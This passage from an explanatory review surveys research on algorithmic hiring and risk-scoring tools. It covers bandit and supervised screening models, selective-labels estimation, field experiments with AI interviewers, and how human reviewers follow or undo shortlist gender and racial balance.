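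Both problems could make the UCB list look more diverse than it would be after a year of real use. The Black and Hispanic share showed no clear downward trend over the 16 months, but the missing results could have kept it high. The share would probably fall if interviews showed that these applicants were less likely to be hired than the algorithm's optimistic scores implied.

Li and colleagues ran simulations that assigned every applicant an interview outcome, to see how the algorithms would behave with complete results. When they made Black applicants steadily more successful, the UCB rule responded to the change sooner than supervised learning did and eventually selected almost nobody else. When they made a minority group less successful, the UCB rule sharply reduced that group's share of selections. The UCB rule therefore doesn't guarantee any group a minimum number of interviews.

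### Would the company have hired these people?

The hiring rates of 32% and 27% are estimates because most of the people the algorithms chose never had an interview. Li and colleagues used three methods to deal with this selective labels problem.

Among the 2,275 interviewees, those with higher algorithm scores were more likely to be hired. To compare this with the recruiters' judgement, the researchers trained another model to predict whom recruiters would interview. Its scores had almost no relationship with hiring, or a slightly negative one. The researchers then used the supervised learning model and the recruiter model to each pick the top half of the interviewees. The company had hired 17% of the people picked only by the supervised learning model and 7% of those picked only by the recruiter model.

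This applies to the whole pool only if the relationship between scores and hiring is similar among the people recruiters rejected, and it may not be. Recruiters could be good at rejecting hopeless applicants but poor at ranking the rest, in which case data on interviewees alone would make them look useless.

**Inverse propensity weighting.** This method uses interviewees to stand in for similar people who had no interview. If recruiters interview one in ten people with a particular kind of CV, each interviewee with that CV counts as ten people. Suppose an algorithm picks 200 applicants:

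| | Picked by the algorithm | Also interviewed by recruiters | Hired | Weight | Estimated hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common CVs | 100 | 50 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Unusual CVs | 100 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 21 | – | 50 |

The company hired 21 of the 60 people it interviewed, or 35%. The weighted estimate is lower, at 50 of 200, or 25%, because it corrects for interviewing too few people with unusual CVs. This estimate is fragile, since one more hire among the ten interviewees with unusual CVs would raise it to 30%.

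The 32% and 27% come from this method. It assumes that recruiters don't use relevant information that is missing from the data. That is more plausible here than in most companies, because these recruiters never spoke to applicants and generally didn't see cover letters. They did see some extra details, such as a university's name, where the data had only its rank and region.

The method also requires that recruiters had some chance of interviewing every kind of person the algorithm picked. Li and colleagues found that none of their estimated chances of an interview were at or near zero. But according to the preprint's appendix, they trained their models on samples with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Unless they corrected for this afterwards, these estimates would be too high, so the check is less reassuring than it seems. The average applicant actually had a 5.7% chance of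 an interview, which corresponds to a weight of about 18.

The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters selected a much larger share of their applicants than others did. If recruiters could spot hidden talent, the applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones. They didn't, which supports the assumption behind the weighting.

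Li and colleagues also used these differences to study borderline applicants, who would get an interview from a lenient recruiter but not a strict one. They split these applicants into two groups, with algorithm scores above and below the median.

| Borderline applicants | Hired | Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| High supervised-learning score | 8.5% | 4.5% |
| Low supervised-learning score | 5.6% | 13.9% |
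| High UCB score | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Low UCB score | 6.3% | 6.9% |

This method assumes that lenient recruiters would interview everyone strict recruiters would interview, and that which recruiter reviews an applicant affects hiring only through the decision to interview. The recruiters seemed to have similar preferences, since the correlation between the scores predicted for strict and lenient recruiters was 0.69.

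The differences in hiring are small and uncertain. Based on the reported standard errors, the gap of about 2 percentage points for the UCB rule has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, and the gap for supervised learning isn't statistically significant either. The difference in the Black and Hispanic share is clear for supervised learning but not for the UCB rule. The results apply only to borderline cases, so they are better evidence about letting an algorithm decide those cases than about replacing recruiters.

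All three methods favour the algorithms, which makes it plausible that the algorithms would have found more people the company wanted to hire. But the claim that the hiring rate would roughly triple depends on the weighting and on the interviewers keeping their standards the same. At a rate of 32%, the company would have hired about 730 people from 2,275 interviews instead of about 230. If it didn't have that many jobs, it would have had to reject people it would otherwise have hired, or hold fewer interviews.

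Li and colleagues acknowledge that interviewers may be biased too and describe their results as a test of how well the algorithms meet the company's own criteria. They had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired, which was too few to draw a firm conclusion about who did the job well.

### Randomising who sees the recommendation

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compare decisions made by humans alone, humans with AI, and AI alone, even when humans have information the AI lacks. Whether the human sees the AI's recommendation is randomized for each case. The human always makes the final decision, so the method can be used where the law prohibits fully automated decisions.

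Suppose candidates are randomly assigned to two groups of 100, and a recruiter chooses 20 people to interview from each group but sees the AI's ranking for only one. Because the assignment is random, both groups contain the same unknown number of suitable people, G, on average.

| | Without the ranking | With the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, interviewed | 8 | 10 |
| Unsuitable, interviewed | 12 | 10 |
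| Suitable, not interviewed | G − 8 | G − 10 |

Nobody knows how many suitable people the recruiter missed in either group, but the ranking reduced that number by two, whatever G is. With enough cases, researchers can therefore estimate the difference between human-alone and human-with-AI decisions, even though they can't calculate the full error rate of either.

This requires that the recommendation affect the outcome only through the human's decision. A candidate who learns that the software ranked them first might behave differently in the interview, which would break the assumption. Seeing the recommendation in one case must also not affect decisions in other cases.

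When the AI decides alone, the experiment gives only a range for the number of suitable people on its shortlist. Suppose the recruiter interviewed 12 of the AI's top 20, six of whom were suitable, and nobody interviewed the other eight. The AI's list could then contain anywhere from 6 to 14 suitable people, so a recruiter's list with eight suitable people could be better or worse. If the two lists had shared 18 names, including all eight suitable people on the recruiter's list, the range would be 8 to 10, and the AI's list would be at least as good.

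The range is narrow when humans and the AI mostly agree, but they often disagreed at the company that Li and colleagues studied. When the UCB rule and the model of recruiters' choices each picked the top quarter of interviewees, they agreed on only 16% of the names, and the company had hired 18% of those people. If the lists overlapped this little in the whole pool, the hiring rate for the UCB list could be anything from 3% to 87% without further assumptions. Much of the precision of the 27% estimate therefore comes from the assumption that interviewees are like other applicants with similar CVs.

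### What happened in court

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit money to be released (cash bail) or can sign a promise to return to court. A risk-scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommends one or the other based on age and criminal history, but not race or gender. The data cover 1,891 first arrests, and the judge saw the recommendation in about half of them, chosen at random.

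The judge disagreed with the tool in about 30% of cases without seeing its recommendation and about 25% after seeing it. Seeing the recommendation didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions, as measured by whether people committed new crimes. Following the tool automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, meaning bail for people who wouldn't have committed a new crime if released without it. This was true overall and for non-white and male arrestees. For non-white arrestees, the tool's overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's.

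Whether the judge or the tool is better depends partly on how serious each type of mistake is. The evidence favoured the judge if unnecessary bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who went on to commit a crime. Below that threshold, it was too unclear to favour either. In their preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) also report thresholds of 1.63 for failing to appear in court and 0.35 for a new violent crime. Llama 3, an openly available language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same information.

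The data cover only about 40% of the cases in the full experiment, and the researchers present the findings as an illustration of their method. The findings also concern one particular tool, so they can't show that recruiters in general make better choices than hiring software, and Li and colleagues' estimates suggest the opposite.

### Using the method in hiring

An employer could use the same design by randomly choosing the vacancies for which recruiters see the ranking. Randomising individual candidates would be a mistake because applicants for the same job compete for the same places, so recommending one affects the others. Recruiters might also apply what they learn from the rankings to other vacancies, in which case randomising by recruiter or by period would be safer.

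At Jobindex, this would have shown whether the ranking or differences between the jobs caused the small gain in gender balance when humans selected candidates with AI.

Only the quality of AI-alone decisions is uncertain. The software can rank every candidate for every vacancy, so an employer that knows its candidates' gender or ethnicity can count exactly how many people from each group are in the top K. The employer doesn't need interviews or hiring results for this count unless the software retrains on them.

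When K is fixed, two shortlists can also be compared without deciding whether it is worse to include an unsuitable person or to leave out a suitable one. A judge can set bail for as many or as few people as they like, but a recruiter with 20 places has to remove one person to add another. If one list has two more suitable people than another, it also has two fewer unsuitable people and leaves out two fewer suitable ones, so it is better however the employer weighs the two mistakes.

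The employer could narrow the range for AI-alone quality by interviewing a random sample of the people whom only the software picked. In the example with eight such people per list, interviewing one of them for each of 50 vacancies would provide 50 results for a group that previously had none.

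## Field experiments with real applicants

A replay of past decisions depends on estimates about people whom nobody interviewed. An employer that runs an experiment can interview some of those people and see what happens. Five studies have tested hiring software in experiments with real applicants, mostly for technology jobs, and most of the results favour the software. But they mainly measure how many people pass interviews, get offers or find work. Only one study reports the make-up of a recruiters' list and a software list of similar length drawn from the same people. The software's list had more women and more people from ethnic minorities, although the recruiters' list was closer to parity.

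### Interviewing people the screeners would have rejected

Cowgill ran an experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on four years of applications to predict who would get a job offer, using the text of each CV but no names or demographic data. About 40,000 people applied during the experiment, and the algorithm approved the 800 or so whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%. The company automatically interviewed a randomly chosen half of the approved applicants. Its usual screeners reviewed the other half, along with everyone the algorithm had not approved. The interviewers did not know about the experiment, and the company based its offers on their assessments.

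Out of every 100 approved candidates, the screeners on their own interviewed about 50, and the override raised this to about 80. (The other 20 withdrew first.) Nobody knows which of the 80 the screeners would have rejected, but because the draw was random, we can work out how those extra candidates did as a group:

pass rate of extra candidates = extra offers / extra interviews

About 37% of the extra interviews led to offers, so 30 extra interviews produced about 11 extra offers. Cowgill reports that candidates selected only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass than those whom the screeners also selected. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer and 12% less likely to show signs of having a competing one, which suggests that other employers had overlooked them too. Once hired, they added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more lines of code per day. Lines of code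 are a crude measure of productivity, but the company did not reward staff for them and colleagues reviewed every contribution, so engineers had little reason to pad their work.

The override increased hiring of what Cowgill calls non-traditional candidates, including women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people with no referral or no previous job. The productivity gains came from these same candidates. The effects were strongest for people whom past screeners had usually rejected but had judged inconsistently, as Cowgill's model of noisy recruiters predicts. But the paper's text gives no selection rates for women or minorities, so the size of the effect on gender and racial balance is unclear.

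The experiment also does not show that the algorithm's own list was better balanced, because the algorithm could add interviewees but not remove any. Suppose the recruiters and the algorithm each choose 50 people, and 30 people, including 9 women, are on both lists. The recruiters' other 20 choices include 10 women, and the algorithm's other 20 include 8. Adding the algorithm's choices to the recruiters' raises the number of women interviewed from 19 to 27, but using the algorithm's list alone would lower it to 17.

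The company had no fixed number of vacancies and made an offer to anyone who passed, so it could add people freely. Cowgill also compared the two methods with equal numbers of interviews. The algorithm's candidates still passed more often, but that comparison doesn't cover the balance between groups.

### Two scores for the same interview

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, come closest to a matched-K comparison. They advertised for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States in 2024 and randomly assigned applicants to different kinds of interview. They invited most applicants to record video or audio answers to five standard questions. A widely used commercial AI tool and professional evaluators from a recruitment firm then scored the same 1,019 recordings. The evaluators watched or listened to the answers, while the tool analysed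 only the transcripts. The tool's developers had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts.

The tool scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men on average. The evaluators scored women 0.11 lower, though this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The tool scored underrepresented minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants in this sample, 0.19 higher on average than everyone else, while the evaluators scored them 0.14 lower.

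The researchers built shortlists from the highest-scoring applicants. Neither the evaluators nor the tool decided whom to hire. The ratios below are calculated from the shares.

| | Everyone scored | Evaluators' top 25% | Tool's top 25% | Tool's top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41.2% | 37.1% | 51.9% | 57.8% |
| Underrepresented minorities | 32.4% | 30.3% | 37.4% | 42.0% |
| Ratio, women to men | – | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.95 |
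| Ratio, minorities to others | – | 0.91 | 1.25 | 1.51 |

The two top-25% lists are nearly the same length, with about 260 people on the evaluators' list and 240 on the tool's. The top-10% lists are not comparable, because the evaluators gave so many identical scores that their top 10% is the same group of about 260 people as their top 25%, while the tool's top 10% has only about 100.

The tool's top 25% is clearly better for women and minorities, but the evaluators' list has ratios closer to 1 for both groups. Which list is fairer depends partly on whether women gave better interviews, which can't be determined from the scores. The shares also combine three jobs whose applicants were 21%, 41% and 71% women, so differences in how many places each job received could affect them. Part of women's advantage in the tool's scores reflects other differences between the applicants. When Avery and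 colleagues adjusted for a standard set of background characteristics, the advantage in unstandardised scores fell from 0.19 to about 0.10 points on a five-point scale.

The evaluators' scores were noisy. They drifted over the working day, and marks for later answers closely followed the mark for the first (correlations above 0.80, compared with about 0.5 for the tool). But noise alone can't reverse the women's lead in the tool's scores. The evaluators could see or hear the applicants, so they usually knew who was a woman. They may have been biased against women, or they may have valued something in the delivery that a transcript leaves out.

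### Did the higher scorers find work?

To check which scores were more accurate, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later and found roughly 80% of them. The table shows how many percentage points more likely each outcome was for applicants who scored one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome | Tool's score | Evaluators' score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 | 3.9 |
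| Employed, among those unemployed when they applied | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| Senior job title | 6.1 | −1.2 |

The tool did better on all three outcomes. But with both scores in the same statistical model, the difference between them is significant only at the 10% level for the first two. The difference is much clearer for seniority, but the researchers had not registered that outcome in advance. The tool's predictions are also weak in absolute terms, since its score accounts for only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job.

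Applicants who found a job somewhere would also not necessarily have done this one well. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same interview platform, so other employers may have assessed some of the applicants with the same tool. A high score could then have helped them get the new job, which would make the tool look more accurate than it is.

The researchers found that the scores predicted later employment about equally well for men and women. This doesn't show whether the tool overrates women, because women and men with the same score could still have found work at different rates.

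### When people decide with the software's help

In the other experiments, software provided information and people made the choice. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) asked people working in the technology sector to assess applicants for a web developer job from their CVs and written interview answers. The researchers randomised whether the assessors saw a score from a commercial AI tool and whether they saw names that revealed gender.

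When the assessors saw names but no AI scores, they rated women substantially lower than men. Either hiding the names or showing the AI scores alongside them closed the gap, so an employer may not need AI to remove this bias. This is probably the experiment with 500 technology recruiters that the Monash University article described, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

Avery and colleagues also calculated the effect of using AI throughout the process. Women's representation rose by 30% at the middle of the assessors' rankings and by 160% at the 90th percentile. Only 410 people completed applications, so the second figure is probably based on few women. Both figures include a change in who applied. They also describe selection by humans using AI, so they do not show who would have been shortlisted on AI scores alone.

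In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested software that interviews candidates for 30 to 40 minutes and gives the recruiter a report on their skills. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1, the recruitment platform that developed the software. In the first experiment, 1,108 candidates for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers then randomly assigned each candidate to a recruiter who saw the report or one who didn't. The recruiters chose the shortlists, and a hiring manager who didn't know about the experiment interviewed the finalists. About 46% of those shortlisted with the report passed this interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it.

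The second experiment had 34,493 applicants for one junior engineering job. In one group, 25,536 applicants had to take the AI interview or risk being overlooked. The other 8,957 went through ordinary screening. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group, and 54% of those from the AI group passed the final interview, compared with 34% from the other group. This difference could be due to chance, though it was statistically significant after adjusting for the finalists' characteristics. Recruiters also had more applicants to choose from in the AI group, which the researchers estimate could account for up to 4.5 percentage points of the 20-percentage-point difference.

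Every recruiter in both experiments also saw a score for how well the CV's keywords matched the job, so neither experiment had a group judged by humans alone or by AI alone. The main results are pass rates, which don't show the balance between demographic groups. The clearest demographic difference was in experience. Aka and colleagues ranked the candidates who took the AI interview by their interview score and again by their keyword score. Those who gained the most places under the interview score had an average of 2.7 years of experience and were younger than those who lost the most, who had an average of 5.6 years. This compares two algorithms, so it doesn't show whether recruiters treat older candidates better, but an employer that switches from one score to the other might make its shortlists less balanced by age.

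*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with about 70,000 applicants. The jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters assessed every interview and made every hiring decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the direct comparison between AI and human interviewers covers 53,660 applications.

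Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. They were also more likely to start the job and stay in it, and those hired were no less productive. Jabarian and Henkel attribute this partly to the AI interviews being more consistent and bringing out more information relevant to hiring. Greater consistency could improve or worsen the balance between groups.

The demographic finding comes from a survey of applicants, in which reports of gender discrimination were half as common after AI interviews, Jabarian says in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* But applicants don't see how recruiters assess everyone else, so their reports are weak evidence about selection rates. There is also no top-K list to compare, because the software did not rank anyone and the number of offers rose instead of staying fixed.

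### Software can change who applies

Comparing two lists from the same pool doesn't show whether the software changes the pool itself. In their 2024 study, Avery and colleagues invited 726 people who had expressed interest in the web developer job to answer the interview questions in writing. At random, they told some that AI would assess their answers and others that a hiring team would.

| Share who completed the application | Told a hiring team would assess it | Told AI would assess it |
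|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 69% |
| Men | 60% | 48% |

Women's share of completed applications rose from 22% to 29%, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). In a separate survey of people working in technology, women expected less bias from AI than from human assessors, while men expected about the same from both.

The 2026 study did not reproduce this effect. When Avery and colleagues told applicants whether AI or people would assess their recorded interviews, the gap between women's and men's completion rates differed by about 2 percentage points between the two groups, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The earlier study found a difference of about 30 points. It used typed answers and took place in 2021 and 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot. The interview format or the timing might explain the different results, but we can't tell which from these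 experiments.

Having to record themselves deterred people in 2026. Only 40% of applicants asked for a recorded interview completed it, while 68% of those invited to a live video interview took part and 85% of those who only had to confirm their interest did so. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, but about as likely to confirm their interest. In a follow-up survey, people who imagined being invited to a recorded interview thought the process was less fair and expected more competition than those who imagined a live one.

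These withdrawals change the selection-rate ratios. Women completed recorded interviews at about 0.88 times the rate of men. Multiplying by this figure gives the ratios for everyone invited to record an interview:

- evaluators: 0.84 × 0.88 = 0.74
- AI tool: 1.54 × 0.88 = 1.36

An employer that counts only completed interviews would conclude that the evaluators' list satisfies the four-fifths rule. If it counts everyone it invited, the evaluators' list fails the rule, and the tool's list still favours women, but by a smaller margin.

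In the second experiment by Aka and colleagues, about 75% of the people invited to an AI interview didn't complete it. Women were 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points more likely than men to drop out, so their completion rate was about 5% lower in relative terms. More experienced people were also slightly more likely to drop out. Together, the characteristics the researchers measured explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out.

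Of the applicants whom Jabarian and Henkel offered a choice of interviewer, about 80% picked the AI, according to Chicago Booth. One likely reason is that the AI was always available. People may feel differently about an AI interview when an employer requires it.

### Why the software did better than at Jobindex

In the Danish study at Jobindex, recruiters contacted a better-balanced group than the top K of the ranking. Some of the apparent conflict with the field experiments comes from comparing balance with quality. The experiments' results on offers, productivity and pass rates concern candidate quality, so they don't contradict the Jobindex finding about balance.

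The studies that measure gender compare software with people who had different information about the applicants. Jobindex recruiters worked mainly from summaries with no names or photographs. The evaluators in the 2026 experiment saw or heard each applicant, and the assessors in the 2024 experiment rated women lower only when names revealed their gender. These differences are probably one of the more important reasons the results vary, but no experiment has tested this by comparing the same software ranking with the choices of recruiters who see names and recruiters who don't.

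The tools also used different data. Jobindex's model matched CVs to job advertisements, so it could penalise women for career paths that are less common in male-dominated fields. The interview tool in the 2026 study had no access to CVs and scored qualities such as communication and dependability. But using CVs does not always disadvantage women. Avery and colleagues also ran about 3,000 applicants' CVs through a commercial screening tool, and women made up about 44% of both the applicants and the tool's top 25%. The study has no recruiter shortlist from the same CVs, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better or worse.

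The training targets also differ. Cowgill's algorithm learned from job offers, which at least required candidates to pass interviews. The interview tool learned from ratings by two or three experts, so one person's prejudice would have had less influence, but a prejudice they all shared would remain. Jobindex's model learned from candidates' replies, many of which probably predate the masking of names and photographs.

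Everyone in the field experiments had applied for a particular job, while Jobindex ranked a whole CV database. An applicant pool probably contains fewer obvious mismatches, so recruiters have less chance to improve the gender balance by removing men who do not match the job.

Finally, the experiments may not be typical of how employers use this software. Companies are more likely to allow an experiment with a tool they expect to work. Most of the experiments that measured gender also took place in technology, where women often face bias from human assessors. In nursing or childcare, where men are the minority, a tool that scores women higher could produce a less balanced shortlist than recruiters would.

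## What reviewers do with a shortlist

Many employers rely on a human reviewer to catch biased software recommendations. Researchers have found evidence that reviewers sometimes correct an unbalanced list, sometimes copy it, and sometimes undo the balance of a list that the software has evened out. In the clearest test of racial bias, people mostly copied the recommendations. A manager can also hire far fewer women than men from a gender-balanced shortlist, even if the manager treats both alike.

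### Following biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés online. In each trial, participants saw a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. The researchers signalled race through names and membership of student and heritage associations, and tested the work histories beforehand to make sure these four men were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention.

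Anyone who chose three of the four qualified men had to take two from one group and one from the other. The researchers therefore measured how often most of the chosen candidates were white. Participants first chose without AI, then with three sets of simulated recommendations, shown in random order: neutral, moderately biased and severely biased. Neutral recommendations named one candidate from each group, while severely biased ones named both from the same group. The researchers based the moderate bias on preferences they had measured in three real language models.

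Eight of the 16 jobs had high status, such as construction manager, and eight had low status, such as housekeeper. The table shows the estimated probability of choosing a white majority, based on 1,526 trials.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favour white candidates | 90% | 85% |
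| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favour non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at close to even rates. With moderately biased recommendations, they favoured white candidates about as often as the software did. Recommendations that favoured non-white candidates shifted choices about as much in the other direction. This fits the earlier field experiment in which AI scores closed the gender gap in assessors' ratings.

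The 90% figure measures how often participants followed the software, not the share of chosen people who were white. If nine participants in ten choose two white candidates and the tenth chooses one, white candidates get an average of 1.9 of the three places and non-white candidates get 1.1, a selection-rate ratio of non-white to white candidates of 0.58. Even a participant who followed the software completely would have had a ratio of 0.5, because the third place had to go to someone it had not recommended.

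Participants also gave up very little by following the recommendations, since the four main candidates were about equally good. The experiment shows that people follow software's advice when choosing between similarly good candidates, but it doesn't show that they would accept a clearly weaker candidate on that advice. The result still matters in practice because Nair and colleagues found that real rankings contain many near-ties.

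### What weakened the effect

Before screening résumés, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily people link racial groups with high or low status. Employers sometimes use similar tests in bias training. Taking the test first made participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs.

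This is weak evidence that such training protects against biased software. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The effect also covered all trials, including those with no recommendations, so it doesn't show that the test made people more resistant to biased advice.

Participants who called the AI's recommendations unimportant were still influenced by some of them. Severe bias in line with racial stereotypes changed their choices by only about 4% on average, while severe bias against the stereotypes changed them by about 49%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice familiar biases more easily. However, participants rated the recommendations after making their choices, so some may have called them unimportant because they had already ignored them. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

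### Earlier experiments with balanced and reordered lists

In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people choosing candidates from a list would preserve its gender balance. They recruited more than 4,900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read eight short biographies for one of 14 professions and chose four people to recommend to a friend. The researchers randomly assigned male and female names to the biographies, and women made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the list.

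When the list was balanced, women received between 47% and 54% of the places in 11 professions, including plumbing, where women were 3.5% of the US workforce. The exceptions were obstetrician-gynaecologists (60%), nannies (58%) and dermatologists (45%). About 100 people judged each balanced list, which gives a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed smaller preferences.

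Changing the share of women on the list didn't remove the preference for women as obstetrician-gynaecologists and nannies, which came mainly from female participants. Peng and colleagues also report that bias disappeared when they counted only each participant's first choice, but this may largely reflect having less data. For obstetrician-gynaecologists, women received 59% of first choices and 60% of all four choices, but the first figure was not statistically significant because it was based on only one choice per person.

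In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) kept the same people on the list and changed their order. They showed 1,079 Mechanical Turk participants lists of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, and participants chose four workers in order of preference. Each list was in TaskRabbit's order, a random order or a "fair" order produced by the LinkedIn method of Geyik and colleagues, which put the women second, fourth and sixth.

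Women were 30% of each list, so 30% is parity in this table.

| Women's share of choices | TaskRabbit order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving help, first choice | 10% | 22% | 28% |
| Moving help, all four choices | 23% | 27% | 29% |
| Event staffing, first choice | 16% | 22% | 29% |
| Event staffing, all four choices | 30% | 31% | 32% |
| Shopping, first choice | 21% | 25% | 28% |
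| Shopping, all four choices | 29% | 31% | 33% |

The fair order mainly helped women become the first choice, which matters much more to an employer hiring one person than to one contacting four. For moving help, a random order produced most of the same gain, which suggests much of the benefit came from undoing TaskRabbit's order. The researchers chose lists that ranked most of the women in the bottom half, so the gains would probably be smaller on a typical list.

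The effect of the fair order also depended on workers' records. On one list, the women had records similar to the men's but occupied the last three places. The fair order raised their share of all choices for moving help from 12% to 22%. On another list, the women had completed far fewer tasks than the men, and the fair order raised their share only from 17% to 18%.

Some participants deliberately tried to balance their choices by gender. Sühr and colleagues read a sample of 100 longer comments, of which about 12% described such an attempt and 35% expressed a preference for treating similar individuals alike regardless of gender. Reviewers can therefore change a list's gender balance on purpose, as well as through prejudice or deference to the software.

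### How an unbiased manager can undo a balanced shortlist

A balanced shortlist can produce an unbalanced group of hires even if nobody prefers men. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* explains this with a model in which an algorithm draws up the shortlist and a manager chooses from it. In the model, men and women are equally able, but women are a minority of applicants. The algorithm must shortlist equal numbers of men and women, while the manager applies the same standard to everyone.

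Suppose 700 men and 300 women apply, and the algorithm shortlists the 50 highest-scoring men and the 50 highest-scoring women. The shortlist then contains the top 7% of the men and the top 17% of the women. If scores follow the same normal distribution in both groups, the shortlisted men score on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants, and the shortlisted women score 1.5 above it.

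Whether this difference affects hiring depends on θ, the correlation between the algorithm's scores and the manager's. Suppose the manager hires 20 people.

- **Correlation of 0.** The algorithm's scores reveal nothing about whom the manager will prefer. Men and women on the shortlist have the same chance, so the manager hires about 10 of each.
- **Correlation of 1.** The manager ranks everyone exactly as the algorithm does. The best 20 of the 1,000 applicants are about 14 men and 6 women. All of them are on the shortlist, so the manager hires them.

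With a correlation of 1, adding women to the shortlist doesn't change who is hired, because the extra women all rank below the 20 people the manager would have hired from an ordinary top 100. This holds only if the manager hires a fairly small share of the shortlist. By about the 71st hire in this example, the manager would have hired all 50 men, so every further hire would be a woman. At a correlation of 0.43, a manager hiring 20 people would choose about 11 men and 9 women.

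At a correlation of 1, the manager hires 2% of the men and 2% of the women who applied, so the ratio of their hiring rates is 1. But women on the shortlist are hired at only 0.43 times the rate of men on it, far below the four-fifths threshold, and an employer could easily mistake this for prejudice. The shortlist is balanced in its make-up, but women are selected for it at 2.33 times the rate of men.

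The model also implies that showing the manager the algorithm's scores could undo more of the shortlist's gender balance, because the shortlisted women have lower scores on average and a manager who defers to the scores will agree with the algorithm more often. A list without scores might preserve the balance better, but the study did not test this.

### From 31% of applicants to 41% of finalists

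The researchers estimated the correlation using records of 799,108 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies. They trained one model to predict from résumés and job details which applicants recruiters would shortlist, and another to predict which ones hiring managers would pass after the first interview. The average correlation between the two models' scores was 0.43. It was higher in finance (0.49) and engineering (0.45) than in legal and public relations jobs (0.35), possibly because a résumé shows technical skills more clearly.

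They then simulated equal shortlists for jobs in which women were a minority of applicants.

| Women's share | Applicants | Shortlist | Finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs studied | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Customer service and account management | 38% | 50% | 47% |

About half of the increase in women's share remained after the manager's choice. Women still did better than without the equal shortlist, since their share stayed at 31% throughout in the simulation that lacked it. Women's selection rate was 0.69 times men's from shortlist to finalist, but 1.55 times men's from applicant to finalist.

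These are predictions from the model, which assumes managers are unbiased. No manager in the data received one of the simulated shortlists. The researchers acknowledge the risk that real managers might react to an equal shortlist by assuming the women on it are less qualified.

The correlation of 0.43 is also uncertain because it is between the scores of two models based on the same résumés. Managers learn other things in an interview, so they may agree less with a résumé-based algorithm. But the model of managers' decisions was not very accurate, and errors in its scores could have lowered the measured correlation.

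### A shortlist that complements the manager

To preserve more of the balance, the researchers propose an algorithm that also predicts how the manager will rate each candidate. It still shortlists equal numbers of men and women with high screening scores, but tries to make the two groups' average predicted manager ratings as similar as possible.

Suppose the men on a shortlist have an average predicted manager rating of 75. Two women are competing for the last place, one with a screening score of 82 and a predicted manager rating of 60, and the other with scores of 80 and 75. An ordinary equal shortlist would include the first woman. The complementary algorithm would favour the second, who has a better chance of being hired.

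The researchers compared seven ways of making a shortlist in further simulations. This one led to the highest share of women among those hired, and the estimated quality of hires fell only slightly. However, a trained model stood in for the manager, and the researchers simulated the candidates' "true" quality because they had no job performance data. The algorithm can also narrow the gap by leaving out men whom the manager would rate highly, so an employer would need to check how often that happens.

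Another reason to use an algorithm that disagrees with the manager is that it can add information. If both are equally accurate but make different mistakes, their assessments together contain more information than two that nearly always agree. An employer that trains its software to imitate its managers loses some of this benefit and also makes an equal shortlist less effective.

### Professionals and paid participants

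Most participants in these experiments were not recruiters, and professionals might resist biased advice better. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) tested 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from human resources and half from banking. The human resources professionals chose whom to hire from 12 pairs of applicants, while the bankers chose whom to lend to.

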